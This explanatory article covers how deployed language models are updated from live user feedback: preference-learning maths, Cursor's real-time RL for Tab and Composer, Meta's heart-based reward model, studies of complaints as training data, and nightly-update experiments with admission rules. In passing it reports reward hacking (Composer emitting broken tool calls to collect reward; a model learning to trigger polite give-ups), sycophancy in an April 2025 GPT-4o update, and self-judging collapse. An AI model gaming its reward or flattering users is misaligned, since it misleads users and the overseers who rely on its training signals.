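# Controlling the human and automated feedback that updates deployed AI models

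## How feedback changes a model that is already in use

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Most developers train on a fixed collection of text and ratings, release the result, and don't change the weights until the next named version some months later. A few keep training the model while people are using it. They record how users react to its outputs, turn those reactions into a training target, adjust the weights, and give the updated model to the same users, whose reactions are then used for the next update.

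This circle is a feedback loop, and one turn of it, from collecting feedback through training and testing to release, is an update cycle. Live feedback is attractive because the people who use a product know things about their own work that no hired rater does. But while a flaw in a fixed dataset does its damage once, a flaw in live feedback changes the model, the changed model draws different feedback, and the next update learns from that. Errors can compound this way, though sometimes they are corrected when users object to what the last update did.

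### Weights, adapters and memory

A company can use feedback without changing the model's weights. It can rewrite the prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, or save notes from finished tasks in a memory that the model reads before starting the next one. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, describe this as a common approach for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor or a command line. The feedback can be as little as one bit per task. In one experiment in *Learning on the Job* (2026), the only feedback available to the memory of an agent with frozen weights was whether the final state of a database was right after each task.

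An engineer can read such a memory and delete a bad entry, but a model can take in only so much text at once. *CLaaS* (2026) cites this limit as a reason to update the model's weights from live use, and proposes a system for doing so.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one user or organisation while the large shared set stays fixed, so a bad update harms only the people who use that adapter. Training the shared weights is riskier because the change reaches every user of the new version, including those who never rated anything. The developer also cannot delete a single wrong lesson from the weights, so they have to go back to an earlier copy or train again.

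### From a reaction to a number

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from what the user says or does next, such as correcting the model, asking the same thing again, or keeping an edit it made. Meta has experimented with both for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists signals that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written comments, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply.

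Scores can also come from an automated grader, which is any program that scores outputs for training, such as a test suite that runs the model's code or a second language model instructed to judge them. A reward model is an automated grader trained to predict how people would rate an output. To build one, a developer takes many pairs of responses that people have compared and adjusts the reward model until it tends to give the preferred response the higher score. It can then score millions of outputs that no person has looked at, but its scores will reflect any mistakes it learned from those comparisons.

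The developer turns this feedback into a reward signal, the number that training pushes the model to increase. Somebody has to decide how much a kept edit or an angry reply counts towards it.

### Learning from pairs and from single ratings

Before training starts, the developer usually sets aside a fixed copy of the model, the reference model. Training then charges the new model a cost, the KL penalty, that grows as its output probabilities move away from those of the reference model. (The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The penalty helps to protect what the model could already do, most of which the new ratings never touch. If training struck the ideal balance between reward and penalty, the result would have the form that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

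$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $y$ a possible output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ the probability of that output under the reference model, $r$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The update raises or lowers each output's old probability according to its reward. If $\beta$ is 1, one extra point of reward makes an output about 2.7 times as likely relative to other outputs. The factor is about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 1.1 when it is 10. A mistaken reward can therefore change the model greatly if the penalty is weak, but a very strong penalty almost prevents the model from learning.

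*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO for short, which works on pairs. For one request, a person has preferred the output $y_w$ to the output $y_l$, and training reduces this loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more likely an output is under $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred output's fraction grows relative to the rejected output's, so it can fall even while the preferred output becomes less likely, provided the rejected output's probability drops by a larger factor. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement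 learning. In its first tests, it did about as well as existing methods that used reinforcement learning, or better, with hardly any tuning.

Pairs are scarce in a live product, because a user normally sees one answer and reacts to that one. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) accepts single ratings. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh losses and gains differently. Following *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), one can write the loss for one rated output as

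$$\lambda_y\Bigl[1-\sigma\bigl(\pm\beta\,(\rho-z_0)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad \rho=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

with a plus sign for a thumbs-up and a minus sign for a thumbs-down. The quantity $\rho$ is the same log-ratio that appears in DPO, written as a difference of logarithms, and $z_0$ is a baseline, roughly how far the model has moved from the reference on outputs in general. Training pushes an approved output above that baseline and a disapproved one below it. The factor $\lambda_y$ lets the developer count one kind of rating more heavily than the other, which is useful when thumbs-up far outnumber thumbs-down. In the experiments of *KTO* (2024), the method matched or beat methods that need pairs, although it had less information to work with.

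Both methods use the label without checking whether it is correct. If someone gives a thumbs-up to a wrong answer because it pleased them, the update makes that answer more likely, just as it would for a right answer.

### Cursor's loop, from Tab to Composer

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published one of the fullest public accounts of a fast feedback loop. SpaceX has since acquired the company, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Cursor began with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. In September 2025 Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an output, the output receives a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable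 and low-reward outputs less probable.

A simplified version of Tab's reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion gives an average reward of $0.75p-0.25(1-p)$, or $p-0.25$. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%, so the two reward values determine how often it makes suggestions. The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes leave the number of accepted suggestions almost the same, so on these figures the main gain was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they did not want.

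Tab's training also shows why this kind of loop has to run fast. The standard calculation for the update averages rewards over the model's own choices, and it holds only if the version now being trained made those choices. Such data is called on-policy. After one update, the existing data comes from a slightly different model, and the only way to get new on-policy data is to release the updated version and record its interactions with users. For Tab, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took an hour and a half to two hours.

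*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor already trained Composer in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but programmers themselves are much harder to simulate, and live training involves real ones.

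A cycle starts from the checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) that users currently have. Software in the editor records how users respond to the model's edits, and most respond within an hour. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, from these interactions. It converts the interactions into rewards and uses them to calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights, with large batches because the signal is noisy.

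The new checkpoint may still be worse in unexpected ways, so Cursor runs it through a set of tests, including CursorBench, a private collection of tasks drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that staler data would make training harder and raise the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

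Feedback from real use cannot build a model from nothing. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano pointed out that people will not use a bad model, and a model without users gets no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies part of the training infrastructure, added that a simulation can try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, while a real request yields one attempt. Tan and colleagues met the same limit in their experiments, where learning from one attempt could leave better behaviour unexplored. Training in simulation therefore comes first. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that stage for Composer's second generation, with groups of attempts at each task and a KL penalty to keep training stable.

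Cursor measured the effect of live training on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users at the same time. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor published neither sample sizes nor margins of error. Kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups are also the kind of reaction that the training loop turns into rewards. Cassano would not tell Sequoia Capital what reward signal Cursor uses, so outsiders cannot judge how independent the test was of the training target.

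### Loops that developers have described since

Cursor's later accounts focus on a slower route from feedback to model updates. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes harder synthetic tasks and short written hints at the points where the model went wrong, and does not mention real-time training. In a conference talk later that year, reproduced in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson explained that the company sorts users' thumbs ratings and comments by the type of weakness they point to. Cursor uses this feedback, along with A/B tests of competing checkpoints, to guide how it writes new tests and training tasks. On this route, a rating affects the weights only indirectly, after someone has interpreted it. Neither account says that Cursor has stopped the five-hour loop.

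In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent Cloud trained a code-completion model on the code programmers finally left in place. Their system waits until the programmer moves on from a spot in the file, then has a second language model trim the code there to the length of a sensible suggestion. It treats the result as the answer the first model should have given. The acceptance rate for the model's suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Meta's feedback loop is far slower than Cursor's. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, relied mainly on paid annotators and reward models, and ran week-long A/B tests of the deployed versions. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, which was the declared aim, but this doesn't show whether people were better off for chatting longer.

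Companies that have never trained a model can now buy tools to run their own feedback loop. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reported that on 17 November 2026 Microsoft added functions to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, that let a customer's experts rate and comment on an agent's recorded steps. Customers can also apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data while Microsoft runs the computing, and each improved version becomes the baseline for the next.

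### Where the loop can fail

A feedback signal may measure something other than quality, as when a programmer keeps an edit because she has not yet noticed the bug in it. The person giving feedback may be careless, or may rate outputs dishonestly to change the model. An automated grader may give high marks to bad work. The model may learn to collect reward without doing the task, as Composer did when it emitted broken tool calls that Cursor was discarding from the training data. Even with sound feedback, an update may change the model too much and damage abilities that nobody was rating. The developer may also release a version it should have held back, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

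## Choosing which user signals to learn from

A person who gets a bad answer may press thumbs-down, complain, rephrase the question, or close the window. A developer has to decide which of these reactions to record as evidence about the model, and that decision affects the rest of the feedback loop.

| Signal | How common it is | Who gives it | When it arrives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
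| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Rare | A small minority, often with strong opinions | Usually during the conversation | Approval of the answer, or of the whole feature |
| Emoji reaction, such as a heart | Very rare | Mostly people in warm or personal conversations | During the conversation | Liking, often for the tone |
| Kept edit | Available for almost every edit | Everyone who uses the tool | Minutes to hours | That the user has not removed the work |
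| Follow-up message | Common, though most pass no judgement | People who continue the conversation | With the next message | What the answer lacked, if the user explains |
| Return visit | Known for every user | Everyone, including people who never rate | Days or weeks | The appeal of the product as a whole |

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and adds that those who do often hold extreme opinions. A model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore learns from an unusual group. Tracking whether programmers keep the model's edits avoids this problem because it covers every programmer who receives one, but it works only where the output goes into a file. In open conversation, the nearest equivalent is the user's next message.

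How often that message carries a judgement depends on what is counted as one. Two papers measured this in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in return for sharing their logs. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages, and 17% were labelled negative, 1% positive and 82% neither. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) also counted messages that only refine the original request, and by its figures about 38% of follow-ups carry feedback. However, a user who asks for a shorter version may be correcting a poor answer, or may only then have thought of asking for one.

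Return visits need no such interpretation, but they come too late for a loop that updates several times a day. By the time a user comes back, they may have seen dozens of outputs from several versions of the model, and the developer can't tell which of them brought the user back.

### What a thumbs-down refers to

Even a rating that someone gives on purpose can be hard to interpret. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), 13 eBay customers tried a prototype and disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a generated item applied to that item or to the whole feature. Their interpretations varied even more when a reply combined text with product listings. A developer who trains a model on these votes may penalise good text because the listings were poor.

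Some customers who were asked to imagine a serious problem, such as harmful content, skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for somewhere to report it. A count of thumbs-down ratings can therefore miss the worst failures. The products also prompted for feedback on bad answers far more often, or in more detail, than on good ones, which skews the feedback towards complaints.

Frik and colleagues recommend putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the output, with a label that names what the user is rating, and then offering optional preset reasons and a text box. They also recommend a separate route for reporting serious problems. They warn that the labels "Helpful" and "Not helpful" could discourage people from mentioning problems such as bias. Preset reasons also need testing, since the eBay employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". These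 findings concern whether people can use the forms, and the benefit to training is untested because nobody trained a model on the resulting ratings.

### How Meta chose the heart

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an unusually specific account of how they chose a signal for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. They wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They concede that the choice often begins with "vibes". They settled on the love reaction, a heart that a user adds by holding a finger on a reply.

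Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. At Meta's scale that is still a lot of data, but it comes from a narrow part of what people do with a chatbot. Hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as they say goodbye. A developer who relies on hearts will learn little about how well the model does other tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula.

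To check the link with satisfaction, Han and colleagues looked at which first-day reactions were associated with retention, meaning that the person was active again between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. They used logistic regression to estimate how each reaction changed the odds of returning (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning), controlling for factors such as the number of prompts the person sent on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's love ratio multiplied those odds by 1.08. The same rise multiplied them by 1.05 for thumbs-up and by 0.93 for thumbs-down.

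These effects are small. For someone with an even chance of returning, multiplying the odds by 1.08 raises the chance from 50% to about 52%. If the ratio counts hearts per reply, a ten-point increase means one more heart for every ten replies, which is a hundred times the average rate. The regression also doesn't show that hearts, or the replies that earned them, caused anyone to return. People who already enjoy chatbots may both leave hearts and return.

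Meta then trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would receive a heart, using 1 million examples with up to ten turns of conversation each. Replies with hearts made up 10% of the training set, a hundred times their natural share, so that the model had enough of them to learn from. The other 900,000 replies counted as negatives, although a user may like a reply and still not react to it. In a side experiment on a public dataset, a reward model trained on single labels like these lost only about 3% in accuracy at ranking pairs of answers, compared with one trained on comparisons.

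On newer conversations held out from training, the reward model scored a loved reply above an unloved one about 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalised proper refusals, since people rarely leave a heart on a refusal. Filtering out such examples with a lightweight safety classifier barely helped, so Meta left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to offset them.

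The researchers also tested whether the score could predict users' reactions to a new model before its release. They averaged the score over the same 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot's model, none trained directly to earn hearts, and compared these averages with the changes in love rate that Meta had seen in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only ten points, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end would make the score a good predictor of hearts. The prediction is less reliable for a model trained to raise the score, which Meta later built, because training can produce replies that score well for reasons absent from all ten versions.

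### Why approval is weak evidence of benefit

A reward model that predicts hearts well has been shown to predict hearts. Whether the loved replies helped anyone is a separate question.

Thumbs ratings have the same weakness. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* examined ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning the exchange might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. Approval was also above average when the chatbot appeared to have actually distorted a user's beliefs, but well below average when it appeared to have distorted their value judgements or actions. This may be because users notice when they have acted against their own interests but not when they have adopted a false belief.

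Retention is also an unreliable measure of whether a model helped its users. Someone who gets a clear answer about a tax form may have no reason to come back, while a lonely person may return every day to a chatbot that leaves them lonelier. People who leave also stop giving feedback, so the next update relies on feedback from those who liked the last one enough to stay. To find out whether a model helped, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on how users felt at the time, such as whether the code ran or whether users still think the advice was good a month later.

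### Do complaints make good training data?

A follow-up message can contain much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, because users who write back often explain what was wrong with the response. Researchers disagree about whether training on these explanations improves a model.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that user feedback is a noisy signal. They collected answers that users had complained about in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations where people were mainly comparing models. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two replacements for each answer, one after seeing the complaint and one from the original request alone. The researchers trained two small models, each with about 7 billion weights, on one kind of replacement or the other.

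Training on the complaint-based answers gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and tied in the fourth. On WildBench, whose requests are longer and harder, it gave worse results in all four, and one score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions. Praise was no safer to learn from, since users sometimes praised models that had complied with improper requests.

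Part of the noise may have come from the software that found the complaints. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback that was there. Because the experiment tested the whole procedure, including this software, the complaints themselves could still contain useful information.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers score the results. They asked a model, without further training, to revise a flawed answer once with the user's complaint and once without it. A second model then checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the larger of the two models tested succeeded in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model succeeded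 in 53% and 26%.

They then showed a judge model both revisions, without the complaint, and asked which was better. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge should always have preferred it. It did so in 34% of 215 such cases from the larger model and 54% of 274 from the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards stylistic polish. If they are right, studies that use automated scoring, such as Liu and colleagues', will underrate feedback that corrects the substance of an answer.

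The real conversations only weakly support this, because their results depend entirely on the automated check of which revisions fixed the problem. Human annotators reviewed 63 of the check's labels, and their agreement with it had a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been sound choices that the check mislabelled. The check also measured only whether a revision did what the user wanted, so obeying a user who was wrong counted as a fix.

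The study's artificial cases give firmer evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took strong answers to hard technical questions, had a model plant one error in each, such as a reversed condition in a program, and generated a matching complaint. Each answer therefore had a known error to repair, and human annotators agreed well with the check for whether it was repaired (kappa 0.81). The larger model repaired 95.6% of the answers with the complaint and 86.3% without it. In the 205 cases where the model repaired the error only when it had the complaint, the judge picked the repaired answer just 55% of the time. These complaints were written to be accurate, but real users are often mistaken.

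Some complaints apply only to the user who makes them. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan has revealed something about their own diet, but other users may want a recipe with cheese. A classifier judged only 47.9% of the real complaints to be applicable to everyone who might make the same request. The researchers discarded the rest before their test, so the 89% and 70% figures cover only the complaints that passed this filter. A developer who trained shared weights on the discarded complaints would impose individual users' preferences on everyone.

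The two sets of results are compatible. A complaint usually helps a model repair the answer it refers to, but training on thousands of such repairs could make the model worse at requests that were clear to begin with. Testing this would require training one model with the complaints and another without them, then scoring both on tasks with checkable answers.

### Methods that learn from ordinary conversations

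Several groups have built training methods on follow-up messages. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects feedback in logged conversations and uses it to construct pairs of preferred and rejected answers automatically. In its dataset, users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of conversations and satisfaction in about 5%.

Wang and colleagues designed DRIFT around that imbalance. It uses each answer that drew a complaint as the rejected half of a DPO pair, and the current model writes the preferred half with the complaint as input. The preferred answers should improve as the model does, although the method doesn't check that a new answer is better than the old one. On WildBench, where Liu and colleagues had found that using complaints did harm, DRIFT raised a 7-billion-weight model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 and a 14-billion-weight model's from 55.1 to 58.3.

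Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In one version, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's reply, and training then favours the rewrite over the original. The model also receives a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations. This is one way to use a complaint that is valid for only one person. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the trained model's answers were preferred to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, against 46.3% for a model trained on rewrites made without the feedback.

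That comes close to the experiment that would settle the dispute, except that the judge was again a language model. Ten human participants preferred the RLHI model to the model it was trained from in 72.6% of comparisons, but they did not compare it with the model trained without feedback. The method also depended heavily on filtering out low-quality data. Jin and colleagues measured a gain of 23.4 points on their user-based test with the filter, but only 2.5 points without it.

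To train the WildReward reward models, Peng and colleagues had a language model grade answers by the user's next message, on a four-step scale from rejection to satisfaction. They dropped the ambiguous cases, which left 186,000 examples. The larger of the two models did worse than most conventional reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, but beat them all on the hard portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers style over substance. For the same amount of data, feedback from more people gave a better reward model. Jin and colleagues likewise found that their model learned more from 1,268 users than from 10.

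Refusals caused trouble here, as they had at Meta. They are rare in such logs, at under 3% of the responses that Liu and colleagues sampled, but users often object when a model rightly declines a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find 572 unjustified objections, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. With the correction, their smaller reward model ranked the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without it. But on harmless requests, the correction cut accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%, because the model now often ranked a refusal above the helpful answer.

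## Deciding which user reactions become training examples

After choosing a signal, a developer still needs an admission rule, which is the test an individual reaction must pass before the model learns from it. Dishonest ratings call for other defences, but honest reactions can mislead too. For example, a shopper may warmly thank an assistant that has failed to find the right shoes, then leave. Counting the thanks as approval will train the model to repeat the failure.

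Most studies of learning from users cover one or a few updates. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models through nightly updates, usually for two weeks but sometimes for up to a year, and compared several ways of deciding what they should learn.

### An experiment in nightly training

The study used Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge (the true outcome, a fixed rule or a language model) accepted some of the attempts. Overnight the system trained an adapter to imitate the accepted attempts and recent examples from earlier nights. The study consisted of 127 runs on two benchmarks.

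Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model reads a request, searches, and has 15 steps to buy something. The benchmark scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request, and Kongsilp counted anything below 0.5 as a failure. A regular exam on 50 tasks that the model never trained on gave each run a score out of 100. In the other benchmark, τ²-bench, the model works in customer service, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or orders in a database.

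When the true outcome was the judge, the average WebShop score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. No deployed product has such a judge for every task, so this was the upper bound. Nearly all of the gain came from the model learning to complete a purchase. Before training, it bought something in 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before.

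### When the model judges its own work

In another set of runs, the model decided which of its own attempts had gone well. These runs improved almost as fast at first, averaging 55 on day 7, but their average had fallen to 27 by day 14. Letting the model also read the user's comments did not help. Those runs averaged 45 on day 7 and 23 on day 14, compared with 14 for runs with no training.

To see whether the decline would pass, Kongsilp let five runs of the version that read users' comments continue for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14, and ended the year at an average of 5, with three of the five at zero. A single run judged by the true outcome was at 61 after a year. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning also declined.

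In the self-judging runs, 17% to 47% of the accepted examples were failures. This may explain the decline, but the runs that accepted more failures did not clearly do worse.

Other researchers have seen the same rise and fall with larger models and different tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that rewards a model generates for itself can help in small or short runs but eventually cause collapse at the scale of a full training set. In one run, the model was rewarded for whichever answer it gave most often. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward the model collected kept rising. A developer who tested self-judging for a week, or watched only the reward, would probably have thought it worked.

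### Polite thanks and the two-question rule

The alternative was a separate model that reads the user's reaction. It receives the request, what the user did next, and what they wrote, but never the output or its true score. Its weights stay fixed, so the nightly training cannot make it more lenient.

An early version did reasonably well with simulated shoppers who reacted plainly to the outcome. It accepted at most seven attempts per run in two weeks, yet four of its five runs ended between 34 and 59. Kongsilp then made the shoppers more realistic, so that some gave up politely, settled for a poor result, or moved on without comment. With these shoppers, a revised reader that estimated only how good the user thought the result was reached 55 and 57 in two runs, but the other three runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

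Each of the three had trained that night on one to three conversations in which the user politely gave up. In one of these, the model had bought nothing, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving. The reader gave this its top score, with a confidence of 0.92.

The next reader first estimates the probability that the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If this is below 0.80, it abstains, and the model learns nothing from the attempt. Otherwise it chooses a score of 100, 80, 20 or 0, but abstains if its confidence in that score is below 0.70. The table follows the examples in Kongsilp's labelling guide.

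| Reaction | Clear verdict? | Score | What happens to the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Yes | 100 | Becomes an example at full weight |
| "Ok, that works" | Yes | 80 | Becomes an example at half weight |
| A new request that builds on the result | Yes | 80 | Becomes an example at half weight |
| "I said size 9" | Yes | 20 | The model retries, changing only that detail |
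| "No, that's not what I asked" | Yes | 0 | The model retries from the start |
| Warm thanks for trying | No | None | Left out |
| "I guess that'll do", "hmm", or silence | No | None | Left out |
| An unrelated new request, with no comment | No | None | Left out |

A retry becomes a training example only if the reader also accepts the user's reaction to it. Abstaining is different from counting a reaction as negative, as Meta did when a reply received no heart.

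The reader was trained on labels from a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, which was unreliable on hard cases. Qwen3-32B misclassified about half of the politely unhappy reactions and about half of the sarcastic ones as approval, even though it had generated them. Kongsilp therefore used 2,000 held-out reactions to choose values for the two thresholds that kept false accepts to 3%.

Both readers then scored the same 2,622 reactions from the earlier runs. The one-question reader misclassified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with only 1.0% for the two-question reader. However, the two-question reader also missed more approvals, counting 59% of plain acceptances such as "ok, thanks" as success, compared with 70% for the one-question reader.

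Four of the five new runs with the two-question reader were between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 for runs judged by the true outcome. The fifth accepted a single give-up on its first night and fell to zero.

### Why a small false-accept rate matters

What counts for training is the precision of admitted feedback, the share of outputs accepted as good examples that really were good. It depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on the reader. If $p$ is the model's success rate, $a$ the share of successes that the rule accepts and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts, then

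$$\text{precision}=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds at 15% of them, producing 150 good attempts and 850 bad ones. With $a=0.70$ and $f=0.158$, the rule accepts 105 good attempts and 134 bad ones, a precision of about 44%. With $a=0.59$ and $f=0.010$, it accepts about 89 good attempts and 9 bad ones, a precision of about 91%. The stricter rule therefore accepts about 16 fewer good attempts and 126 fewer bad ones.

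The values of $a$ come only from plain acceptances, and the values of $f$ only from give-ups and polite complaints. Many other successes and failures drew silence or some other reaction, so these figures are not the precisions of Kongsilp's runs.

The same rule becomes less precise as the model's success rate falls. At a 50% success rate, the two pairs of values give precisions of 82% and 98%. At 5%, they give 19% and 76%. A bad update therefore makes the next batch of examples worse, even if the reader has not changed. A developer can also solve the formula for the highest false-accept rate, $f$, that meets a target precision. To reach 90% precision at a 15% success rate with $a=0.59$, $f$ must be no higher than about 1.2%. Even a false-accept rate of 3% would give only 78% precision.

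Precision is not the right test for every training method. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning that uses both accepted and rejected attempts, and finds that learning continues as long as $a$ is greater than $f$, with errors mainly slowing it down. By that measure the two readers are almost equal, with $a-f$ at 0.54 and 0.58. Even a model that only imitates accepted attempts should improve when trained on a large batch that is 44% good, if only 15% of its own attempts were good beforehand.

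However, Kongsilp's batches were tiny. The runs that used a reader accepted between zero and six attempts on the first night, and at 44% precision, two accepted attempts will both be failures about 31% of the time. Failures also carried more weight in the runs that collapsed, because every step of an attempt counted as a separate training example, and a failure could last 15 steps while a success took three or four. If every failure ran that long, a batch in which 44% of attempts were successes would get only about 15% of its steps from them. Kongsilp later counted each attempt once and waited for five new examples before training, but two of five runs still collapsed.

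The kind of error also matters. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while a false accept that the model can learn to trigger may stop progress or cause collapse. Polite give-ups are the harmful kind because a model can trigger them by buying nothing. Once it buys nothing every time, there are no successes left to accept as training examples.

### How strict should the rule be?

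The runs that the two-question reader had kept near the top fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, no better than self-judging. Runs judged by the true outcome still averaged 62. Only 2–10% of the examples in the declining runs were failures, so contamination is an unlikely cause. But the reader accepted only about two examples a day, compared with 20 or 21 in the runs judged by the true outcome, and missed nearly nine in ten of the model's successes.

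Runs with the early reader had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer examples, so scarcity, the obvious explanation, may not be the cause. Kongsilp leaves the question open and proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two examples a day. If those runs also lost their gains, scarcity would be the cause.

A looser rule did better in an experiment with real people. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers described abstract shapes to a model, which had to pick the right ones from a set of ten. The model then judged each of its own moves from what the worker said next. Over six rounds of use and retraining, the share of games it completed rose from 31% to 82%. The original model, tested again in the last round as a control, completed 33%, so the improvement did not come simply from workers getting better at explaining.

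Chen and colleagues compared a classifier that sorted reactions into positive and negative with one that could also label them neutral. Adding the neutral label gave slightly cleaner data but less of it, and the two-label classifier produced the better model. More than 90% of the moves that classifier accepted had drawn a positive or neutral reaction. The workers could see every move the model made and had little reason to respond positively to a wrong one. Making a filter stricter mainly removes good examples when it already lets in few bad ones.

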